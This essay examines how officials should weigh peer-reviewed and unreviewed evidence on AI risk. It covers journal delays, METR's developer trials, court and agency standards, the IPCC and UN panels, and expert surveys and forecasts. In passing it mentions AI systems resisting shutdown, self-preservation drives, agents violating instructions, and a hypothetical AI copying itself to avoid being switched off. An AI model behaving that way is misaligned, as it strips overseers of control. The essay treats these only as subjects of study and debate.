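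Bareis and colleagues chose these databases because they expected the standards for inclusion to guarantee rigorous scrutiny, including of how well papers were argued. Instead, they found a collection of bold claims with little support. Many writers assumed that AI would become conscious but didn't explain how. Others calculated probabilities of catastrophe that Bareis and colleagues thought gave a false impression of precision. Almost none discussed the chips, money and political conditions that any future AI would depend on.

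The peer-reviewed papers also contradicted each other. One philosopher argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, while another argued that the growth assumptions behind such forecasts lack evidence. This is normal in philosophy, where reviewers judge whether an argument is worth discussing more than whether its conclusion is true, but it means that officials can't tell from acceptance alone which conclusion is right.

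Bareis and colleagues' sample leaves out a lot of research on AI risk. They searched for papers that combined AI with "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", and for phrases such as "rogue AI" and variants of "uncontrollable AI". The search could miss papers that described the same danger as "misalignment", "loss of control", "power-seeking" or "deception", which are the terms that people who run experiments on AI systems tend to use. The criteria also excluded papers that mention existential risk only briefly, as an experimental paper might in its introduction. The sample was therefore probably more speculative than the field as a whole.

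The databases narrowed the sample further because they are built around journals and cover machine-learning conferences unevenly. Bareis and colleagues also excluded preprints, company reports and papers not in English. They could not include anything that appeared after September 2024, and much of the experimental work on deceptive AI systems came out later.

Because of these omissions, the review cannot show that research on AI risk in general is unsubstantiated. It does give some evidence that peer reviewers let unsubstantiated claims through, since the missing papers would not improve the ones that Bareis and colleagues read. But Bareis and colleagues' verdict depends partly on what they think a good paper should contain. Someone who argues that a very capable AI system would resist being switched off may not need to discuss the supply of chips, because the argument is about what would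 happen if such a system existed. Many arguments for the risk also do not require AI to be conscious.

Their own article contains small errors that its reviewers missed. It calls the program that mastered the board game Go "Aleph Alpha", which is a German AI company; the program was AlphaGo. It also dates Newsom's veto of SB 1047 to August 2024, but the veto came in September. Neither mistake affects the argument, but a reviewer could have checked each in a minute.

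### Results that go out of date

A sound paper can still mislead an official if it arrives too late. *Nature* received the replication paper on 3 March 2025 and published it on 1 April 2026, almost 13 months later. The delay did little harm because the findings the paper tested were already at least seven years old, but a delay that long is much worse for research on AI tools.

METR's trial of AI coding tools, which Cotra used in Planned Obsolescence to illustrate how AI outpaces research, is a good example. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could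 use AI on each task. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not give themselves easier ones when AI was allowed.

Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted large time savings. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to less experienced programmers, other kinds of project or later models.

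METR posted the paper in July 2025, within weeks of finishing the experiment. In August it began a new trial with newer tools and 57 programmers, 10 of them from the original group. By February 2026 it had concluded that the new data were unreliable (METR 2026). More programmers than before refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

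This kind of selection makes AI look less useful than it is. A programmer who expects AI to cut a 20-hour job to 2 hours has the most reason to keep that job out of the experiment, so the tasks on which AI would save the most time are missing from the average. The raw time savings were 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thought the true saving was probably larger but could not say by how much.

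METR planned other designs, such as shorter experiments with higher pay and tasks that participants could not choose. It also turned to surveys, which are quicker but easier to doubt. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The first estimate refers to a time when programmers in the original trial thought they were working faster than they actually were. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

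If Becker and colleagues had withheld their paper until a journal as slow as *Nature* published it, it would have come out around August 2026. By then METR had been saying for six months that AI probably made such programmers faster. An official who read only peer-reviewed work would have learned about AI slowing these programmers down after the effect had probably ended.

Reviewers do not cause all such delays. Bareis and colleagues submitted their article almost 11 months after their database search, and the journal published it about five months after that. Delay also matters less for claims that do not depend on which tools are current, such as an argument about why a system might resist shutdown. A measurement of what AI tools can do may be out of date within a year.

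### How far publication should change an official's mind

A made-up example can show how much an official can learn from a claim's publication status. Suppose an official gives a speculative claim a 10% chance of being true, and that 40% of true claims of this kind get published, compared with 20% of false ones. Nobody knows the real rates. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 would be true and 900 false, and they would divide as follows.

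| | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 40 | 180 | 18% |
| Not published | 60 | 720 | 8% |

In Bayes' rule, publication has a likelihood ratio of 40/20, or 2, so it doubles the odds that the claim is true and raises the official's estimate from 10% to about 18%. Non-publication has a ratio of 60/80, or 0.75, so it lowers the odds by a quarter and the estimate from 10% to about 8%. Most of the published claims are still false, and more of the true claims go unpublished than get published.

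Non-publication is stronger evidence against a claim when the claim, if true, would almost certainly have been published. If researchers got 90% of true claims published and still only 20% of false ones, an unpublished claim would have a 1.4% chance of being true. These rates might apply to a claim that a cheap drug cures a common disease, if its supporters have had ten years to test it and good reason to want the credit. Non-publication is also stronger evidence when the official knows that reviewers rejected the paper because they found a mistake.

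Non-publication is weaker evidence against a claim when few people try to publish claims of that kind. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and that journals publish only 4% of true claims and 2% of false ones because most of the people who make them work at companies or institutes that issue their own reports. Publication still raises the probability to 18%, because true claims are twice as likely to be published, but non-publication lowers it only to 9.8%. Non-publication is also very weak evidence against a report that came out last month, research that a company keeps secret for commercial reasons, or work on a subject that journals avoid regardless of quality.

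The ministry official with the unreviewed report on loss of control is probably closer to this last case. By setting the report aside because no journal has published it, the official would be treating the missing review as strong evidence against it, when it may be almost no evidence. The official would learn more by asking the institute whether it ever submitted the work, when, and what the reviewers said.

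### Should journals review papers before publishing them?

Heesen and Bright think that peer review before publication should end. They judge it only by how efficiently it helps scientists produce knowledge. Under their proposal, researchers would post their work online when they thought it was ready, and that would count as publication. Others could comment, and the researchers could post new versions. Journals would then review the published papers and put the best ones into collections.

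The benefits they expect are that other scientists could build on a result immediately, reviewers would spend less time on papers they would never have chosen to read, and a few editors would no longer have so much power over which ideas get attention.

Heesen and Bright's argument that little would be lost is more controversial. They write that there are so many journals, with such different standards, that almost any paper can get through review somewhere. So if review sorts good work from bad, it must do so by getting better papers into more prestigious journals. But they cite evidence that prestigious journals retract more papers, and that the papers they publish exaggerate effects more and do not use sounder methods. They also cite studies in which reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict.

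This evidence is weaker than it looks. Prestigious journals may retract more papers because more people check the papers they publish, as happened with Surgisphere. The NeurIPS committees were inconsistent, but they did clearly better than a lottery. In 2021, the two committees' average scores for the same papers had a correlation of almost 0.6.

Heesen and Bright say that on each criterion the evidence either favours abolishing review before publication or favours neither side, so they conclude that abolition is better however someone weighs the criteria. But where evidence is lacking, they score the two systems as equal. This treats an unmeasured benefit as if it did not exist, which is a risky way to decide whether to dismantle an institution. They acknowledge the uncertainty and ask for more research.

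They find too little evidence on some criteria, including the one that matters most to governments, which is how well peer review assures outsiders of a paper's quality. They accept that it gives policymakers and other outsiders some assurance that at least one fairly disinterested expert thought a paper worth publishing. But they argue that this assurance may make people overconfident, and that those who want to mislead the public already exploit the prestige of reviewed papers. A journal that chose papers after other scientists had responded to them could offer a better guarantee, though readers would have to wait longer for it.

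In *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022), the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom argues that Heesen and Bright ignore the burden that changing systems would place on science and overlook ways in which review before publication can reduce bias. For example, an unknown researcher has a better chance of a fair reading when reviewers do not know who wrote the paper, whereas readers choosing among thousands of posted papers may pick famous names. Heesen and Bright had discussed a similar worry and admitted that they could not settle it.

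Rowbottom's remaining objection to abolishing review before publication is that scientists would publish many more papers. This has probably become a more serious problem since 2022, because AI has made it much easier to write a paper that looks competent. Officials would find it even harder than scientists to pick out the good ones. In machine learning, though, abolishing review before publication would change less than this suggests, because researchers already post many papers as preprints and officials already have to decide which to read.

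## What do governments, courts and scientific panels accept as evidence?

Courts, regulators and scientific panels were deciding which unreviewed work to trust long before researchers began posting preprints about AI. Hardly any of the rules they have developed require work to have passed a journal's peer review. Most treat peer review as one sign of quality among several and add another check, such as cross-examination in court or a review that an agency arranges itself.

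### Expert witnesses in American courts

A judge usually cannot postpone a case until scientists have settled the relevant question. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man on trial for murder wanted the jury to hear that he had passed an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. The appeals court ruled against him because the test had not gained general acceptance among specialists. Many American courts applied this standard, which is close to requiring expert consensus, for the next 70 years.

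The Supreme Court replaced the "general acceptance" test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, for their children's birth defects. The company's expert had read more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused such defects. The families' experts relied on laboratory and animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure, and a new analysis of data from the published studies. The lower courts had rejected that analysis partly because it had not been published or submitted for peer review.

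The justices held that federal judges should ask whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and fits the facts of the case. Justice Harry Blackmun suggested that judges consider whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often the method gives wrong answers, what standards govern its use, and how widely specialists accept it. No single factor is decisive. Blackmun thought that scrutiny by other scientists makes flaws more likely to be found, but he also wrote that some propositions are "too particular, too new, or of too limited interest to be published".

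The families still lost when the case returned to the appeals court in 1995. The judges applied the new test and excluded the experts again. They noted that the experts had developed their opinions for the lawsuit and that, after years of litigation over Bendectin, none had published his work on it or sought formal review. The judges counted this heavily against the experts because they had had plenty of time and reason to publish.

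New York and some other states still use versions of the *Frye* test. Courts applying it would probably exclude testimony that AI will cause human extinction, because experts disagree about that. Under *Daubert*, the lack of any known error rate for such predictions might be a bigger obstacle than the lack of a journal article.

Courts can risk admitting some unpublished work because the opposing side has a strong incentive to challenge it and can question the expert under oath. The ministry official with the institute's report on loss of control has no opposing side, and would have to pay someone to look for the report's weaknesses to get the same benefit.

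### Review that agencies arrange themselves

A December 2004 bulletin from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees US agencies, sets their rules for peer review. Before an agency publishes scientific information likely to have a clear and substantial effect on important policies or business decisions, outside specialists must review it. The agency chooses the specialists and checks them for conflicts of interest. If a scientific assessment could have an effect of more than $500 million in a year, or is novel or controversial, the agency must also respond to the reviewers in writing and, where feasible, let the public comment.

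The bulletin covers what the government publishes, so an agency may still draw on unreviewed sources if its own document then goes through review. The bulletin notes that journals vary a lot in how intensively they review, so an agency may accept a journal's review as adequate or decide that it needs a more rigorous one. Agencies can skip the review when they have urgent health or safety information to release.

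Executive Order 14303, which President Trump signed in May 2025, defines the "gold standard science" that agencies must follow. Unbiased peer review is one of nine criteria, along with reproducibility, openness about uncertainty and freedom from conflicts of interest. Agencies may rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise pertinent. Experts disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is highly unlikely, and the order provides no way to settle that, but an official who doubts that AI could cause one might cite this restriction as grounds for ignoring the possibility. The order also puts a senior political appointee in each agency in charge of alleged violations. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter objecting that such appointees could overrule researchers.

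In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, the US Supreme Court threw out a strict new exposure limit because the regulator had not shown that workers faced a significant risk under the existing one. But the leading opinion said the regulator did not need anything approaching scientific certainty. Where scientific knowledge was limited, the regulator could make cautious assumptions as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supported them. This standard requires less than consensus, because the support of a reputable minority might be enough.

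### What people send to regulators

Before a US agency issues a rule, it generally has to invite and consider public comments, so people outside government supply much of the evidence. In the comments on AI that Tran and colleagues studied, 41.9% of the citations to research were to papers that were still preprints on the day the comment was submitted. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later passed peer review, and more may follow because some are recent. An agency that refused to read preprints would therefore have ignored hundreds of papers that reviewers later accepted.

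Government documents show a similar pattern. Suh and Byrne, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that preprints rose from 5% of citations in AI policy documents in 2015 to 40% in 2024.

None of this shows how much weight officials give to preprints, because a comment can cite a paper that nobody at the agency opens. Tran and colleagues describe another study, of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. The researcher suspected that agencies often mention comments to build a record that will stand up in court.

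There is some evidence that interested parties use unreviewed sources to put weak claims before regulators. Hemmerich and colleagues examined comments on tobacco rules proposed by the US Food and Drug Administration, and found that opponents of the rules relied more than supporters did on sources that had not been peer-reviewed and on sources with conflicts of interest. A regulator might therefore reasonably be more suspicious of unreviewed work when a company with money at stake submits it. In the AI comments, however, businesses did not cite a significantly larger share of preprints than other groups after Tran and colleagues adjusted for comment length and differences between individual organisations.

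Requiring peer review would not stop people from choosing the papers that suit them. Furnas and colleagues compared the research cited by congressional committees and think tanks on the two sides of American politics, and found that only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides. Each side could have cited only peer-reviewed work and still presented a different picture of the science. An official in that situation needs someone to read both sets of papers together, which is the job of a scientific panel.

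### The glaciers that were to vanish by 2035

The best-known such panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. It gives priority to peer-reviewed papers but may also use grey literature, because journals publish little about some of the subjects it covers, such as what a particular industry spends on cutting emissions or how farmers in poor countries cope with drought. In its 2001 assessment, peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references on the physical science of climate, 59% of those on the effects of climate change and only 36% of those on reducing emissions.

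In 2007 the IPCC made a mistake with this kind of source. Its volume on the effects of climate change stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Glaciers hundreds of metres thick cannot melt that quickly. The date came from a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist* based on an interview with a glaciologist. A reviewer for the Japanese government had asked how certain the claim was, but the IPCC left the date in.

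In January 2010, the IPCC's leaders expressed regret and admitted that the authors had not properly applied the panel's standards. Its procedures already required authors to assess the quality of any unpublished source before using it. Nobody had traced the claim to its source, though doing so would have taken an afternoon and required no training in glaciology. An official can trace a striking claim about AI in the same way.

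The InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures later that year. It recommended clearer rules on which unreviewed sources were unacceptable, and visible flags on any unreviewed sources that authors used. The IPCC's member governments tightened the rules but decided against the flags. Authors now have a particular responsibility to check the quality of grey literature, and must make copies of hard-to-obtain sources available to reviewers. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and blogs and social media are not acceptable.

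The IPCC's member governments did not ban grey literature. A ban would have prevented the glacier error, but it would also have excluded much of the IPCC's evidence on reducing emissions.

### How the AI panels choose their sources

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* has a looser rule. It cites some work that is not peer-reviewed, because the field is developing so fast, but it commits to citing only high-quality sources. By its criteria, a good source is original and influential among scientists, describes its methods and discusses why it used them, points out its own limitations, answers objections in good faith, and represents earlier research accurately.

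An official without technical training could apply some of these criteria, such as whether a paper has a section on its limitations. But the criteria mostly concern how well researchers have written up their work. The Surgisphere paper on hydroxychloroquine described its methods and acknowledged limitations, but its data were untrustworthy. Influence is also a doubtful criterion, because new findings have not had time to become influential and influential findings can be mistaken.

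The writers do make one common source of bias easy to spot. They put an asterisk next to references that an AI company published, and next to preprints written mostly by company staff. For example, OpenAI's own account of its model GPT-4o has an asterisk, while the paper on AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of biological molecules, has none because it appeared in *Nature*. The asterisk is much like the flag that the IPCC turned down.

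In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues distinguish risks by the kind of evidence behind them. They consider the evidence on harms from AI-generated media robust. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they rely on modelling, laboratory studies, theoretical analysis and forecasts they commissioned. Readers can therefore tell that claims about loss of control rest on different evidence from claims about deepfake fraud.

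The United Nations General Assembly created its own panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members the following February, from more than 2,600 applicants. Every year, the panel must summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, without recommending policies or covering military uses. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. The United Nations says their findings are not subject to its review or approval. At the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

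The United Nations' scientific panel on AI first met in March 2026, and by July it had produced the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report lists 386 references, including a few duplicates. Many are articles in journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, but there are also dozens of preprints, safety policies and technical reports from AI companies, stories from Reuters and the Associated Press, and two posts on Habr, a Russian website for programmers. Some of these sources would not be acceptable under the IPCC's rules.

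Some of the unreviewed sources are probably the best available. The panel cites a blog post in which engineers at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox web browser, report fixing 423 security bugs in April 2026 after using advanced AI models to search for them. In 2025 they fixed 20 to 30 a month. The engineers know how many bugs they fixed, and a journal could hardly have published the figure by July. The panel also relies on Anthropic's description of what its own model Mythos can do, a subject in which the company has a commercial interest.

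The panel worked quickly and planned to consult outside experts more widely only after this first publication. An inconsistency in the text suggests haste. The summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while a later chapter gives roughly 60% compared with 1940, and only for the United States.

The panel agrees with the *International AI Safety Report* about the evidence dilemma, which is that evidence may arrive too late to be useful. These are not two independent opinions, because the panel cites that report on this point and Bengio leads both groups. The panel adds that the dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable". It recommends testing AI systems on realistic tasks, examining what happens inside them, and monitoring them after release, which would all provide evidence sooner. But it admits there is little evidence on whether existing rules and voluntary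 commitments work, so a government that wants proof before it acts will have trouble finding it for both the risk and the remedy.

The United Nations panel also states that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, will not violate their instructions, and that cases of their doing so are accumulating. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. Both statements seem correct, but they are easy to misread, because the lack of a guarantee means only that nobody has ruled out a catastrophe, not that one is likely or unlikely. Science cannot guarantee that a new drug will never kill anyone either, but regulators still approve drugs because trials give them an idea of how often that might happen. There is no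 comparable estimate for advanced AI.

### Data that only companies have

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that managing these risks will require coordination among many actors with different interests and values. Those actors include the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and these companies hold most of the current data on those systems. A panel that accepted only peer-reviewed work would exclude much of that data, because companies usually release it in their own reports, if at all.

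Admitting company reports solves only part of the problem. The United Nations panel notes that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mostly receive the results that developers choose to share. It contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders assess under common standards. Even if everything a company published were true, it could mislead a panel by leaving out the tests that went badly, and peer reviewers would not catch this either.

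### Acting on findings that nobody has published

In December 2026, governments acted on research that two AI companies had deliberately not published. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before making the announcement. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

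Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the most sensitive US government networks, had urged the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the Americans had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. If they had been allowed to act only on peer-reviewed work, both agencies would have had to ignore the discovery until someone published it, and publication could have shown attackers what to do.

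Several checks took the place of publication. Two competing companies had separately found weaknesses, although they have not disclosed whether they found the same ones. The companies then briefed the US government, and a second government's specialists vouched for the result. Mathematical claims suit private checking because a small group of experts can go through a proof step by step or try an attack on a test system, but nobody can check a prediction that AI will escape human control in the same way.

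The agencies also had a remedy ready that specialists had examined in public. The White House's June memo, *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), had already instructed federal agencies to adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers and to remove as much of the risk as feasible by the end of 2030. The new standards came out of a ten-year process in which cryptographers from many institutions tried to break the candidates. So the secret finding gave officials a reason to speed up a change they had already decided to make. If the finding turns out to matter less than they feared, they will have lost some money and convenience by moving early.

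Only days before, on 30 November, Anthropic had published a new attack on some of the mathematics related to those standards, and a group of outside specialists quickly concluded that it did not break the standards. They didn't need a journal to do this, but they did need the papers, and nobody outside a small circle has the papers for the December findings.

People who cannot see the evidence have to trust those who can, and the NSA's record is mixed. In the 1970s it helped IBM design a federal encryption standard. The reasons for parts of the design stayed secret, so outsiders suspected a deliberate weakness. Around 1990, academic researchers published a powerful new method of attack and found that those parts made the standard more resistant to it. But in 2013, leaked documents indicated that the NSA had promoted a random-number generator with a hidden weakness, and US standards officials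 then advised people to stop using it. Confirmation from Britain gives some protection against being misled in this way again, though less than confirmation from a country that shares intelligence less closely with the United States.

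## What can expert surveys and probability estimates tell a policymaker?

An official who cannot check an argument about AI, and has no reviewed paper that settles it, may ask what most experts think. Expert agreement is a good guide only when the experts have evidence that outsiders lack and have reached their views separately, rather than guessing or all reading the same few essays. Surveys about AI and extinction show how many experts are worried but reveal much less about how well founded the worry is.

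### The 5% survey

The most quoted number comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In autumn 2023, the survey went to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Respondents to one question estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers, so someone who wants a more alarming headline can accurately report a figure more than three times the median.

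Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who led the survey, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of the people who answered a first question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Self-selection can have a much larger effect in other samples. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard gave a median of around 50% to a similar question.

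Grace's last point is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the 5%. It is also a little worrying, because if people who have hardly considered a question give the same answer as people who have studied it, studying it may have had little effect on the answer.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. Respondents gave even odds that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave the same odds for 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

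Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* pointed out that the 5% headlines came from a preprint, but peer review would have helped less than this implies. AI Impacts' first survey, from 2016, was published in a journal, whose reviewers could check the sampling, wording and statistics but not whether the respondents were right. A reviewed survey can establish that researchers hold an opinion, but the opinion remains as speculative as before. A strict peer-review-only rule would therefore have the odd result of admitting a poll of researchers' opinions while excluding the unreviewed arguments behind them.

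### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated the beliefs behind experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, known in slang as "P(doom)". Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses. Field asked them how much they agreed with nine statements, rather than asking for probabilities.

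The survey found that 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want colleagues to work on it. Campaigners on either side can therefore quote the survey in their support.

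Field found two clusters of belief among experts. Some see AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while others expect advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation. The first group knew less about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with such ideas than from disagreement with them.

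The evidence that unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts leads people to dismiss the risks is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Skepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, because people who find a subject implausible have little reason to learn its vocabulary. When Field gave respondents a short passage to read, their opinions hardly changed, whichever passage they got.

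Field's abstract also states that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but according to the results, 21% knew it fairly well or better and 37% knew at least a little about it. An official who read only the abstract would underestimate how many of the experts knew of the concept.

### Two expert panels in 2026

Newer studies use more careful survey methods. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the panel's average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10%, assuming governments and companies carried on as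 usual.

A catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. This definition covers very different events, including ones like Hurricane Katrina, which cost more than $100 billion. The risks also overlap, so the 18 figures can't be combined as if the risks were independent, and the researchers warn against doing so. That calculation would put the chance of escaping all 18 at no more than 0.9^18, or about 15%.

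The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a panel that answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first results, from 339 experts. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes a survey from May and June 2026, with questions about disasters of different sizes and about scenarios of slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. The answers depend heavily on the event and the date.

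| Event caused by AI | By | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050 | 62% |
| Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities (Saeri and colleagues) | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Over 10% of people die within five years, after slow AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2100 | 2% |
| The same, after rapid AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2100 | 10% |
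| Extinction or permanent disempowerment (Grace and colleagues) | No date | 5% |

The two 2026 panels are hard to reconcile. The institute's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance that AI would cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave nearly the same chance to a catastrophe from one kind of risk by 2030, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Perhaps they were thinking mainly of financial losses or harm to democracy. One figure is also a median and the other a mean, which affects the comparison. Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as summaries of belief rather than real-world frequencies, but they also argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable, and those frameworks presumably refer to real-world frequencies.

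Estimates from individual researchers are even less comparable. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

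The panels are probably more useful for tracking how expectations change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, also from 2026, experts predicted how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, and a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May. If experts tend to underestimate the pace of AI, an official should give more weight to their answers about the rapid world, where they thought a catastrophe was five times as likely.

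Reports on expert panels can also contain mistakes. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers found that the institute had misreported a question about what the panel would later judge. The institute corrected its report without a journal's involvement.

### Forecasters who argued for months

Experts answer a survey in a few minutes, and their answers might improve if they had time to argue. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 experts on various risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Over about four months, participants made forecasts, explained them and tried to change each other's minds, and they could earn money for persuasive arguments.

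At the end of a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Among the AI experts, a quarter said 0.25% or less and a quarter said 12% or more. Only about 30 AI experts answered the question, according to Rose Hadshar, and roughly half of all the experts in the tournament dropped out, so the 3% may not represent the field.

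The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with people it chose because they disagreed. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. They found the concerned experts through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, so this group was not a random sample of people worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

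The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Argument did not account for all of this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Both gave a probability of about 90% that AI would outperform humans at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But they disagreed about how quickly such systems would surpass people in everything, how often they would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly,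 while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

Part of the gap also came from the study's definition of existential catastrophe, which included a collapse only if it lasted at least a million years. When the researchers asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%. The groups gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that AI would lead to extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Several sceptics said a risk of 1% was already high.

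The study's most practical result may be its list of events that would change people's minds. One of the best was a finding by 2030, from METR or a similar group, that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations like this. Still, the researchers estimated that learning whether this happens would close only about 5% of the gap.

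### How many forecasts would expose a bad forecaster?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor use the tournament's results to argue that governments should ignore such numbers. They say nobody can derive the probability from past cases, because extinction through AI has no reference class, or from theory, because no well-tested theory describes how AI and its governance will develop. People have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by estimating how many computations a brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far shakier than asteroid science, and knowing the date would not tell us whether people could control such a system.

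That leaves judgement, which people sometimes trust because the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that predicting elections accurately is no evidence that someone can predict extinction accurately. They add that a forecaster could vastly overestimate small risks and still have an excellent record.

One thought experiment has two forecasters, F and G. F always knows the true probability of an event. G knows it too but never gives a forecast below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. They forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A judge scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. G does worse only on events with a true probability below 1%, which are one event in a hundred, and loses little even on those. On average, F scores about 0.000025 points more per forecast.

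Luck makes individual scores vary by about 0.32 points, nearly 13,000 times F's lead. Averaging over *N* forecasts divides the effect of luck by the square root of *N*, so for F's lead to exceed that effect, *N* must be at least about 13,000 squared, which is more than a hundred million. For the Brier score, another common measure, which uses squared errors, Narayanan and Kapoor put the number at around a trillion.

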